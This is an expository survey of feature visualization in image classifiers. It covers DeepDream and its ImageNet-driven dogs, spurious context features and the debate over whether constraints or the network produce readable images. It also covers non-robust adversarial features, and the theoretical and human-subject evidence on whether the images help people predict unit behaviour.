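Each activation's own gradient is multiplied by the activation itself, so units that respond strongly affect the pixels more than units that respond faintly, and units that are off have no effect. As a pattern gets stronger, so does its influence on the next step.

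Suppose two linear units take input from separate sets of pixels, each with weights whose squares add up to 1, and the photograph gives them activations of 3 and 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, every step multiplies both activations by 1.1. After ten steps they are about 7.8 and 1.3, so the strong pattern is still six times as strong as the faint one. Maximizing the plain sum instead would add 0.1 to each activation at every step and give 4 and 1.5. Squaring therefore keeps the picture closer to what the photograph already contained. Google's code fixes the overall size of each step, which prevents runaway growth, but each activation still changes in proportion to its current value.

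The kind of pattern that appears depends on both the chosen layer and the photograph. Low layers add strokes and simple ornament because their units respond to edges and textures, while higher layers add animals and buildings. In *Inceptionism*, the blog post that introduced the method, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) report that horizons tend to fill with towers and pagodas, and leaves with birds and insects.

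A second image, such as a photograph of flowers, can also steer which patterns appear, without retraining the network. For each position in the original image, the code finds the position in the guide image with the best-matching activations. It then adjusts the original image to maximize the dot product of the two sets of activations.

### The stated purpose, and the dumbbells

Mordvintsev and colleagues presented their techniques as a way to understand how networks classify images, improve network design, and check what a network has learned in training. They claimed only that the amplified photographs give a "qualitative sense of the level of abstraction" a layer has reached. They also wondered whether artists might use the method.

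Their best-known example of checking a network started from random noise rather than a photograph. When they synthesized images for the class "dumbbell", all four pictures they published showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They concluded that the network had not fully separated the object from its surroundings, and suggested that it might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

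The pictures are good evidence that arm-like patterns raised the dumbbell score. They don't show that the network needed an arm to recognize a dumbbell, or that an arm alone would have been enough. If a dumbbell adds 5 to the logit and an arm adds 2, a search for the highest score will produce both, even if 5 is enough for a correct answer. The Conversation went too far in July 2015 when it took the example to mean that the network could not distinguish what is essential to an object from what accompanies it. Testing that would require photographs of dumbbells without arms and of arms without dumbbells. The post reported no such test, and it did not count the arms in the training photographs.

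Later work supports the general idea. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the training photographs of school buses, the synthesized images changed accordingly. In *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues split each class's logit into components and used an adversarially trained network to synthesize an image for each of the most promising ones. Where the image mainly showed something other than the object, they looked for real photographs that contained this other feature but not the object, a check Google had not made for dumbbells. They found 322 such features in 233 ImageNet classes.

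For "hummingbird", the feature was a bird feeder, fully visible in about 15% of the training photographs. Four classifiers labelled pictures of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", in some cases even when bees, which have their own class, were sitting on the feeder. Ice hockey players in a photograph were enough to produce the label "puck".

For each of 100 classes, Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs that didn't contain the object but that at least two of the four classifiers still assigned to the class. "Dumbbell" is one of these classes, so classifiers do make this kind of mistake with dumbbells, although that doesn't prove that arms misled Google's network. Context still affects newer models that process both images and text. *SpurLens* (2025) tested five of them with accompanying objects that GPT-4 suggested. The strongest cues for dumbbells included kettlebells,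 yoga blocks and fitness trackers, and they shifted the models' accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points.

### Why there were so many dogs

The dogs in DeepDream images came from the choice of classes for the ImageNet contest. In 2012 the organizers replaced 90 of the 1,000 classes with dog breeds to test whether programs could make fine distinctions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). That brought the number of breeds to 120, or 12% of the classes. Animals of all kinds make up 398 classes (*Bugs in the Data*, 2022).

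This also helps to explain the eyes. *Why DeepDream Dreams of Doggies* (Hertzmann, 2020) points out that ImageNet also has many classes of household objects, but these rarely appear in the pictures. One possible reason is that a saxophone and an umbrella look little alike, whereas all birds have eyes and beaks. A unit that detects eyes is useful for hundreds of classes. Only three classes are of people, one of them "scuba diver", and people are correspondingly rare in the pictures.

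The best test of this explanation is to change the training photographs. The same procedure produced arches, windows and towers when used with a version of InceptionV1 trained on Places, the collection of scene photographs. The artist Mario Klingemann trained a network on album covers, with "skull" as one of the categories, and it tended to turn faces into skulls. In *DeepDream Creator Unveils Very First Images After Three Years*, Klingemann described this to Bailey (2019) as a way out of "PuppySlug territory", after the nickname for DeepDream's dog-like creatures.

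It is less clear whether the number of dog photographs or the need to tell breeds apart matters more. Evans favours the second explanation, but ImageNet has both many dog photographs and many breed labels. Training a network on the same photographs with a single "dog" label would separate the two effects. Either could lead to many units for snouts, ears and fur, and a sum over the whole layer includes all of them. More selective targets bring out other things, such as the chalice-shaped bowls that Kogan (2015), in *Deepdream prototypes*, found by amplifying one part of mixed3a.

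### From a blog post to an auction

Alexander Mordvintsev worked on Google's SafeSearch filter in Zurich and studied neural networks on the side. According to Miller, in *DeepDream*, Mordvintsev had the idea after waking in the night on 18 May 2015, though Bailey reproduces an early image dated 16 May. Mordvintsev told Bailey that the experiment was meant to add realistic detail to a photograph, but that the detail it added was unexpected. The pictures spread quickly inside Google, and one leaked on Reddit before outsiders knew how it was made.

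The blog post followed, dated 18 June. It soon had more than 2,300 comments, which according to KQED ranged from contemplative remarks to "Should I be scared?" On 1 July, in *DeepDream* (2015), Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code under that name and invited people to share their results with the tag #deepdream. Running the notebook required some technical skill, but web tools and apps soon let anyone upload a picture. By the end of July, according to Know Your Meme's *Google DeepDream*, there was a web interface from Psychic VR Lab, a dedicated Reddit forum, and a processed scene from the film *Fear and Loathing in Las Vegas*.

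Artists also took up DeepDream, including Memo Akten, Gene Kogan and Kyle McDonald. On 26 February 2016, Google and the Gray Area Foundation for the Arts held an exhibition and benefit auction in San Francisco. In *Exploring the Intersection of Art and Machine Intelligence*, Tyka (2016) announced 29 works, some made with other techniques such as style transfer, which redraws one image in the style of another. The sale raised about $97,600. According to memo.tv's *All watched over by machines of loving grace* (2015), the most expensive work, at $8,000, was Akten's print based on a satellite view of GCHQ, the British intelligence agency.

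Bailey recalls that the style was everywhere for about a month and then became kitsch. Mordvintsev was happier with the outcome and told Bailey that many people had gone into machine learning because of DeepDream.

### Dreaming, hallucination and imagination

Google began the talk of dreams, using the word in quotation marks under images made from noise in its June post and then in the name of its July release. The press and public often dropped the quotation marks. Popular Science's *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* said that Google's servers apparently dream, and a MetaFilter (2015) discussion was titled "Teaching the machine to hallucinate". Miller later wondered whether Mordvintsev had found a way into the machine's unconscious.

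InceptionV1 ordinarily turns an image into 1,000 scores and never draws anything. In DeepDream, a separate program changes the image's pixels while the network's weights stay the same. A weak response to a bird-like cloud is not a hallucination, since units respond slightly to many things and the classifier may still give the right label. The bird appears because the program keeps editing the picture until it contains one. Slate (2015) made much the same objection at the time, describing a computer that picks out certain patterns and reinforces them.

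DeepDream can still be useful in research on human hallucination. The neuroscientist Anil Seth used it in a "hallucination machine" to simulate what happens when a person's expectations dominate perception, according to Stack Abuse's *DeepDream*. Modeling human experience this way does not require the network to have any experience itself.

Akten went further than most critics in *Journey through the layers of the mind* (2015), arguing that there is no such thing as a "puppy-slug" and that the pictures are noise with a particular distribution, onto which viewers project the animals. This is right about the whole creatures, because nothing in the sum of squares rewards a complete animal. A snout can grow wherever the units for snouts are active, whatever the body around it looks like. But the snouts can't come only from the viewer, because the same viewers see arches instead when the network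 was trained on Places.

The case for imagination is somewhat stronger. Evans argues that networks trained only to label photographs can produce a basic form of visual art, which suggests that people may not need a special instinct for art to make it either. Evans acknowledges that the pictures lack overall coherence, emotional expression and variety. People also still chose the photograph, the layer and when to stop, though Brueck (2016) half-jokingly called Google's software the "painters".

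A DeepDream picture shows which patterns raise a layer's activity when the optimization starts from a given photograph, and roughly how complex those patterns are. It can also expose a peculiarity of the training set, as the dogs did. It reveals little about any single unit, because all 512 units in mixed4c contribute at once.

Mordvintsev and Olah turned to that problem next. Google later described this as moving from what is "interesting to the network" to what individual neurons do. The images in *Feature Visualization* revealed detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings. Google's Lucid library, which makes both kinds of image, grew out of the work on DeepDream. Mordvintsev also kept returning to the original network, and told Bailey that it could produce "a beautiful universe of patterns" for anyone willing to be more selective.

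## Does the image show the network or the constraint?

Activation maximization produces noise unless researchers add suitable constraints, which can yield images of fur, wheels and towers. Critics have therefore asked whether the recognizable content comes from the network or from the constraints. The question is hard to settle because nobody knows in advance what a hidden unit detects, so there is no correct picture to compare the image with.

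### The argument against the images

The argument starts from two premises that the people who make the images largely accept. The first is that an unconstrained search produces patterns closely related to adversarial examples. *Feature Visualization* calls these patterns a kind of cheating and concludes that useful images need "some kind of prior, regularizer, or constraint".

The second premise is that researchers choose the constraints by looking at the results. An essay also titled *Feature Visualization*, on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems, argues that this implicitly optimizes the methods to produce images people can understand. Researchers keep a change to the procedure only if it makes the images clearer to them.

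Suppose one constraint makes a unit's image look like fur and another makes it look like an unfamiliar texture. Researchers would probably keep the first constraint, whether or not the unit responds to fur in photographs. After many such choices, the images will look clear even for units with no clear function, so clarity is weak evidence that an image is correct.

This conclusion applies more to some constraints than to others. A penalty on fine detail contains no information about fur or wheels, so if the same penalty gives fur for one unit and wheels for another, the difference must come from the network. The penalty may still have removed something else that the unit responds to. A generator trained on photographs does contain information about what things look like, so it can add a background or complete an object that the unit only partly detects. The 2017 Distill essay acknowledges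 that a learned prior can make it unclear what came from the network, and Görgün and colleagues call this a key drawback of generative models.

According to Zhou and colleagues, an explanatory image should activate the unit strongly and stay close to natural images, but these aims often conflict. Putting too much weight on activation leads to noise, and too much on naturalness leads to generic pictures that have little to do with the unit.

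### What a high activation proves

Defenders of the images can reply that it doesn't matter how an image was made, because anyone can feed it back into the network and measure the activation. If the activation is higher than for any photograph, the unit responds strongly to that image, whether it was produced by a gradient search, produced by a generator or painted by hand.

The readable image does activate the unit strongly, but so does the noisy one. When Fel and colleagues removed the constraints that made their class images readable, the average logit more than doubled. If high activation were all that mattered, the noisy image would be the better description of the unit.

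The measurement also applies to the whole image, not just the parts a viewer notices. If a picture of fur gives an activation of 20, the visible fur might contribute 5 and a faint pattern that people overlook the other 15. The high activation alone does not separate the two, but blurring the picture or showing the network photographs of fur would help.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observed in *Don't trust your eyes* that synthesized images usually activate units much more strongly than photographs do. The images therefore show how a unit behaves outside its normal range, but researchers mostly want to know how it responds to photographs.

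The Distill essay makes the stronger claim that optimization separates the causes of a unit's response from things that merely accompany them. This is plausible for the dog and the tennis ball, because if a unit responds only to dogs, the gradient won't push the image toward including a ball. But optimization finds what causes a very high activation in a synthesized image, which may differ from what causes an ordinary activation in a photograph.

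### The view that the noise is real evidence

Although the argument so far treats the noise as a mistake, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks are sensitive to such patterns because the patterns help them classify photographs. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, and a pattern that people can't see may predict it as well as ears or a tail do.

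They considered two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1, and defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. A feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

where E is the average over all images. It is robust if it remains useful after the most damaging small change δ that the rules allow:

E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

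Two pixels can illustrate the difference. Pixel A averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Pixel B averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. For both pixels, the class averages are two standard deviations apart, so they separate the classes equally well. If an adversary can change each pixel by 0.2, the average in the first class can fall from 1 to 0.8 for pixel A and from 0.1 to −0.1 for pixel B, so only pixel A is robust.

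If the pixels vary independently along bell curves, the best linear classifier weights each one by its average divided by its variance. This gives a weight of 1 for A and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for B. Activation maximization would therefore produce an image made almost entirely of B, although a person would say that the classes differ mainly in A. A constraint that suppresses B would produce the image the person expects. That image would correctly show that the classifier uses A, but it would hide B, which provides half of the evidence.

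Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real networks use features like B. They worked with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a version of ImageNet reduced to nine broad classes. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly so that a standard network assigned it to a class they had chosen, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels look wrong, such as "cat" on a photograph of a dog. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

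| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row gives the strongest evidence. Under a fixed rule, every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "frog". A network that learned from the visible shapes would then call dogs in the test set "cat" and score below the 10% expected by chance on CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied largely on the invisible changes.

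Gabriel Goh objected that, with random labels, the small changes could carry traces of visible features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that this was possible and said they had designed the fixed rule partly to exclude it.

Ilyas and colleagues argued from these results that the image priors used in feature visualization hide features the network uses. They also argued that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on non-robust features.

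The experiment does not show that all the noise in a synthesized image is useful evidence. It made small changes to photographs and dealt with whole classes, whereas feature visualization often starts from random noise and deals with hidden units. Some of the noise also comes from strides and pooling.

Some adversarial changes do not exploit useful features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit aberrations in one classifier. They did not transfer to other networks, and new networks could not learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this result and replied that they had claimed only that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the errors, so fixing bugs would not eliminate adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both categories and uses the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples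 that exploit blind spots in a particular set of weights. A viewer cannot tell by looking whether a noisy pattern is a useful feature, a bug or a trace of the architecture.

Researchers also disagree about how unfamiliar the useful patterns are to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, a readable image would leave out less than Ilyas and colleagues feared. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

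### Networks that need no regularizer

Adversarial training offers a way to test this account, because it discourages a network from using non-robust features. At each step, the procedure looks for the small change to a training image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimize

E[max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L_θ(x + δ, y)],

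where L_θ is the loss and ε limits the size of the change.

For classes that follow bell curves, Ilyas and colleagues proved that this kind of training makes the classifier act as though every pixel varied more than it does. A simplified version adds 1 to each variance in the two-pixel example. The weight of A becomes 1/2, or 0.5, and the weight of B becomes 0.1/1.01, or about 0.1. The image that activates the classifier most now consists mainly of A, the difference that people see.

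Something similar happens in large networks. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, then maximized units in the layer just before the logits using plain gradient steps and no regularizer. The resulting images were recognizable. A given unit produced the same concept whether the search started from noise or from a photograph, and the test photographs that activated it most also showed that concept.

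The same procedure failed on a standard ResNet-50, producing images that looked meaningless or barely differed from the starting image. Regularized images of the same layer in InceptionV1 and VGG16 were more attractive, but Engstrom and colleagues still saw no consistent concepts in them.

In a second experiment, they altered one photograph until its activations in this layer nearly matched those of a completely different one. With the standard network, the altered photograph often still looked like the original. With the adversarially trained network, it came to resemble the second photograph, and they could not get a close match until they allowed much larger changes than those used in training. This network's readable images are therefore unlikely to be just a by-product of ignoring tiny changes.

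These results refute the strongest version of the criticism, that the readable part of an image always comes from a constraint on the drawing. They do not show that the images of InceptionV1 reflect that network, because adversarial training produces a network with different features. Engstrom and colleagues describe adversarial training as a human prior, since researchers choose which changes the network should ignore. The constraint is now applied during training instead of during drawing. This helps interpretation, because a constraint in training changes what the network does, and a plain search can then show the result.

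### Whether photographs activate the same units

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether synthesized images and photographs have similar effects inside standard, unaltered networks. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. The tests of unaltered networks matter more for ordinary research.

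They reasoned that if a synthesized "cat" shows the features a network uses to recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same intermediate units as photographs of cats do. They chose class outputs because these have a known function, unlike hidden units.

They picked ten ImageNet classes at random and made ten images of each with the 2017 method, using InceptionV1. In each layer, they compared the activations for pairs of images by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the activations have the same rank order for both images and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They then rescaled the results so that 1 was the similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 was that of two photographs from different classes.

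Suppose two cat photographs have a correlation of 0.30 in some layer, a cat and an airplane 0.20, and a cat photograph and a synthesized cat 0.21. The rescaled score is (0.21 − 0.20) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1, so in this layer the synthesized cat is only slightly more similar to the photographed cat than an airplane is.

The real score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

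The mismatch in the earliest layers is not very troubling, because a synthesized image can have unusual colours and textures and still show the right object. The mismatch in the middle layers is a bigger problem, because *Feature Visualization* describes units there as detectors for parts of objects, and a good image of a cat should contain a cat's parts.

However, the correlation depends on where each activation occurs. An image filled with copies of a cat's face might excite the right units in the wrong places and get a low score. The rescaling accounts for differences in layout between photographs of cats, but those photographs rarely repeat one face across the whole frame. The test covered only class outputs, in one network and with one method, so it is weaker evidence about images of hidden units. Geirhos and colleagues add that passing such a test would not prove that an image is trustworthy.

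*Feature Accentuation* (2024) followed up this finding with a method that starts from a natural photograph and strengthens whatever excites the chosen unit. Unlike conventional visualizations, the resulting images drove units through the same circuits (chains of connected units) as natural images. The accentuated images even followed the typical circuit for a class more closely than the photographs did.

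Some of this similarity is unsurprising because much of the photograph remains, but that doesn't explain why the altered images came closer to the typical circuit than unaltered ones did. Following the gradient therefore does not have to lead away from normal processing. But the result depends on the photograph used, so it may not reveal a preference for something the photograph lacks.

### Silent units, and what a unit is for

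The mismatch is more extreme in units that photographs never activate. Geirhos and colleagues found that 0.69% of the channels in ResNet-50 never fire on ImageNet, yet their visualizations look ordinary. The usual cause is a normalization step that rescales a channel's values and adds a constant. If this step makes all the values negative, the ReLU sets them to 0. The weights leading into the channel still determine which pattern would most increase its value, so activation maximization can still draw that pattern.

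The picture correctly shows what would excite the silent unit, but it does not show that the unit has no effect on how the network classifies any of those photographs. In practice, few channels are silent, and they are easy to detect by recording their activations on a set of photographs.

Activation maximization uses only the part of the network between the pixels and the unit, so changing every weight leading out of the unit, even an active one, would leave the image exactly the same.

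The snow unit from the earlier husky example might add 2 to the "husky" logit in one network and subtract 2 from the "camel" logit in another network that is identical up to that unit. Feature visualization would produce the same picture of snow for both, although the unit has a different function in each. Dataset examples have the same limitation.

### What the maximum leaves undetermined

Even a perfect image of what excites a unit most would give little information about its response to other images. Geirhos and colleagues formalized this observation as a theorem. They assumed that feature visualization works ideally and supplies the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with both activation values. They asked whether someone could use this information to predict the activation for any other image.

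Let x be the share of an image that fur covers, from 0 to 1, and consider two units:

- f(x) = x, which responds in proportion to the amount of fur.
- g(x), which stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and then rises in a straight line to 1.

Both units have an activation of 0 when there is no fur and 1 when fur fills the image, so their visualizations can be identical. But at x = 0.9, f is 0.9 and g is 0. Anyone who has seen only the visualizations must make the same prediction for both units, and will be wrong by at least 0.45 for one of them. They can't even tell whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

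The proof uses a pair of functions that differ even more. One stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises to 1, while the other reaches 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5, any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. In the worst case, the visualization is therefore no better than ignoring it and always guessing 0.5, which is never wrong by more than 0.5.

The theorem covers neural networks, including trained ones, and still holds for functions that are increasing or piecewise linear. The problem can arise with ordinary functions such as f = max(0, x) and g = max(0, 100x − 99), each of which a single ReLU unit can compute.

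Knowing that the activation never changes faster than x does would rule out g and leave f as the only function that fits. The visualization also determines the whole function if that function is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

Even for a linear function of two pixels, an image that maximizes a unit's output may not show which pixel the unit depends on. Suppose pixels x₁ and x₂ range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and one unit computes x₁ while another computes 1 − x₂. An image with the first pixel white and the second black gives both units their maximum of 1, and the reverse image gives both their minimum of 0. But if both pixels are white, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

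An actual search can give more information than the theorem assumes. For the first unit, the gradient with respect to x₂ is zero, so an unconstrained search would leave that pixel at its random starting value. Repeating the search would show that the pixel varies and therefore doesn't matter. Researchers can also make several diverse images and look at photographs across the whole range of activations.

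The theorem also concerns the worst case. For every function that a viewer predicts correctly, there is another with the same visualization that the viewer gets wrong, but training may rarely produce functions that viewers get wrong. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a person may therefore predict a particular unit well without contradicting the theorem. They leave open whether ordinary training on ImageNet tends to produce units that people can predict well.

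They looked for preliminary evidence that simpler units are easier to understand, using 84 units for which an earlier experiment had measured how well visualizations helped people. They started the search from strongly activating photographs and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps. For a linear unit, the direction would not change. Units whose gradients turned less in the first steps were somewhat easier for people to understand, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the interpretability score. A second measure, how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with the score.

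Geirhos and colleagues call feature visualizations a useful tool and hope that their criticism will lead to more reliable ones, perhaps for networks designed to have simpler units. They recommend that, until then, researchers use the images to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it, and always combine them with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

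## Measuring whether the images help people predict a unit

Geirhos and colleagues proved that even perfect images of a unit's extremes can, in the worst case, be useless for predicting its other responses. Experiments with people are needed to find out whether the images help with the units that real networks learn. For years, researchers judged the images mostly by looking at them.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticized this habit. A vivid picture can make viewers feel that they understand a unit, whether or not the picture represents it accurately, and researchers who look through pictures one at a time may pick the ones that confirm their expectations. Leavitt and Morcos advised readers to be most sceptical of the pictures that seem most intuitive.

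They wanted researchers to keep using intuition, but to turn it into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions is not such a hypothesis, because nobody knows what finding would contradict it. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" can be refuted, but it is weak, because such neurons could exist without mattering. A strong hypothesis predicts the size of an effect. For example, if a network needs curve-detecting neurons, then ablating them should lower its accuracy on round objects, and ablating more selective neurons should lower it more.

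According to Leavitt and Morcos, pictures of a unit encourage three assumptions: that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit is responsible for a distinct part of the network's task, and that the unit is typical of the network. They also asked for controlled experiments with people, and pointed to discouraging results for saliency maps. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that such maps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures, and Alqaraawi and colleagues found that they helped only slightly in predicting a network's output on new images. Later experiments on feature visualization address the first assumption.

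### Choosing between two photographs

The first of these experiments appeared in the same month. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested images made with the 2017 recipe for units in InceptionV1. Each trial went as follows:

1. The participant saw nine reference images that strongly activated a unit and nine that gave it its lowest activations. Depending on the trial, these were all synthesized or all photographs.
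2. Between them were two new photographs, one from near the top of the unit's ranking of 50,000 ImageNet photographs and one from the very bottom.
3. The participant chose the photograph that they thought activated the unit more, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the correct answer.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew about convolutional networks judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesized images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with synthesized images, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. In a second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, the corresponding figures were 72% correct with synthesized images and 91% with photographs.

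The synthesized images therefore helped, but the photographs helped more, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline. One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. The researchers replied that people mostly want to know how units respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but it means the test could not measure whether synthesized images reveal preferences that no photograph satisfies.

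The second experiment also varied how many images participants saw and whether these included weakly activating ones. When they saw only one strongly activating image, participants scored about 65% with synthesized images and 73% with photographs. Showing more images or including weakly activating ones tended to improve scores, especially with photographs.

The scores of the 10 experts and 13 lay participants did not differ significantly, so it was reasonable to recruit paid workers online for later studies. Nine of the 45 units in the first experiment were ones that researchers had picked because their images looked clear. People did slightly better on these than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not significant. Published examples may therefore be fairly representative, although an experiment with ten people and nine such units could easily miss a moderate difference.

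Participants disagreed about how intuitive the synthesized images were, and some found them exhausting to interpret. Three stressed that the weakly activating images were important to their choices. Borowski and colleagues admitted that they were often surprised when participants chose correctly and did not know how the participants had done it. A control experiment six years later suggested a partial explanation.

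### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

*Feature Visualization* argues that synthesized images separate what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies it. If so, the images should help people predict how covering part of a photograph changes the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1, made two copies, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square in each. In one copy the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

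The participants were 323 online workers and two of the researchers. Each worker saw only one kind of reference image. Workers were right 68% of the time with synthesized images and 60% of the time with no reference images. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesized images, and partly blurred photographs all gave 66% or 67%. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but the synthesized images had no significant advantage over the others.

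People could beat 50% without references because some covered areas obviously matter more than others. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy in which the square hid the more uniform area. People who saw reference images of any kind did only about three to five percentage points better than these simple rules.

The two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The design of the task may partly explain them. In the blurred photographs, only the patch that mattered most to the unit was sharp, which should have been a strong hint, yet these photographs helped no more than ordinary ones. A square of fixed size may also cover a dog's eye together with half its face, so even someone who understood the unit could not always tell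 which square mattered more. Participants did better when the unit's activations for the two copies differed more. Some units, such as one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, were much easier than others.

The result still counts against the claim about causes. A synthesized image should have given people an advantage on this kind of question when a unit responds to dogs but not to the tennis balls beside them.

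### Larger networks and harder pairs

Both experiments used only InceptionV1. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test in which people choose between two photographs, using nine networks that ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs, while others were first trained on 400 million images from the web. Researchers had reason to hope that scale would help, because a network with more units might not need to make one unit respond to several things.

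The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. No network was easier to understand than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. Neither more parameters nor more training data made a clear difference.

People predicted the units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 significantly better than those of the standard version when they saw synthesized images, but not when they saw photographs. This improvement fits Engstrom and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes synthesized images recognizable. Even for the adversarially trained network, photographs were far more helpful.

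For two networks, ResNet-50 and a version trained on images with text, the researchers also made the pairs less extreme. In the mildest variant, the more strongly activating photograph still activated the unit more than about 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthesized images. The units that people predicted best on easy pairs were not reliably the ones they predicted best on harder pairs.

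The harder pairs might have been an unfair test if moderate activations came from a different kind of image than the strongest ones. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes a sudden change in the unit's behaviour less likely but does not exclude it, because two kinds of image can produce overlapping activations. Either way, people who had seen the images that activated a unit most strongly could predict little about its response to a photograph that activated it only somewhat less. The theorem of Geirhos and colleagues allows for this failure, which occurred here in ordinary trained units.

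### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Testing every unit in InceptionV1 this way would have cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look. DreamSim's developers had tuned it to match people's judgments.

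Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images for a unit and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. For a new photograph q, s(q, E) is its average similarity to the images in E, and

Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻)

measures how much more it resembles the first set than the second. If q⁺ is the photograph with the higher activation and q⁻ the one with the lower, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

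p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

α sets how strongly the program favors one answer over the other, and the researchers fitted it to people's scores on 5% of the units. The average of p over 20 pairs is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score.

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. Then Δ(q⁺) is 0.3, Δ(q⁻) is −0.1, and the difference is 0.4. If α is 5, p is σ(2), or about 0.88.

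When the references were photographs, the score agreed closely with the human results from 2023, with a correlation of 0.98 across networks and 0.80 across individual units. About 30 people had judged each unit, so the human scores were somewhat noisy, and even a perfect measure would have reached only about 0.82 across units. The researchers also used the score to pick the units that should be easiest and hardest in two networks, then tested them on 236 new participants. As predicted, people found the first group easier than randomly chosen units and the second group harder.

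Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest. Much of what researchers know about individual units comes from this network, so their impression of units in general may be too favourable. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

Scores also changed during training. In a ResNet-50, units scored above chance before any training, apparently because many depended on colour. The average rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined while the network's accuracy continued to improve. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones. A high score therefore means that a unit is easy to predict, but not necessarily that it is useful to the network.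 Training a network to maximize the score might just produce more colour detectors.

Other automated measures use different criteria. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a system that scores how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is and whether those examples contain several distinct meanings. It also reports user studies comparing these scores with people's perceptions.

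### Tests by the developers of new methods

The experiments in which people chose between photographs mostly tested the 2017 method. Newer methods might do better, but so far most of the tests of them with people have been run by the researchers who developed them.

MACO, the method that fixes the amount of detail in an image, was developed partly in response to a disappointing result for attribution maps. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) reports that these maps helped real users find biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. One possible reason is that the maps show where in a photograph the important information is, but not what the network detects there. Fel and colleagues tested MACO by having people choose from a set of options. Görgün and colleagues repeated this procedure when they introduced VITAL, and their own method did best.

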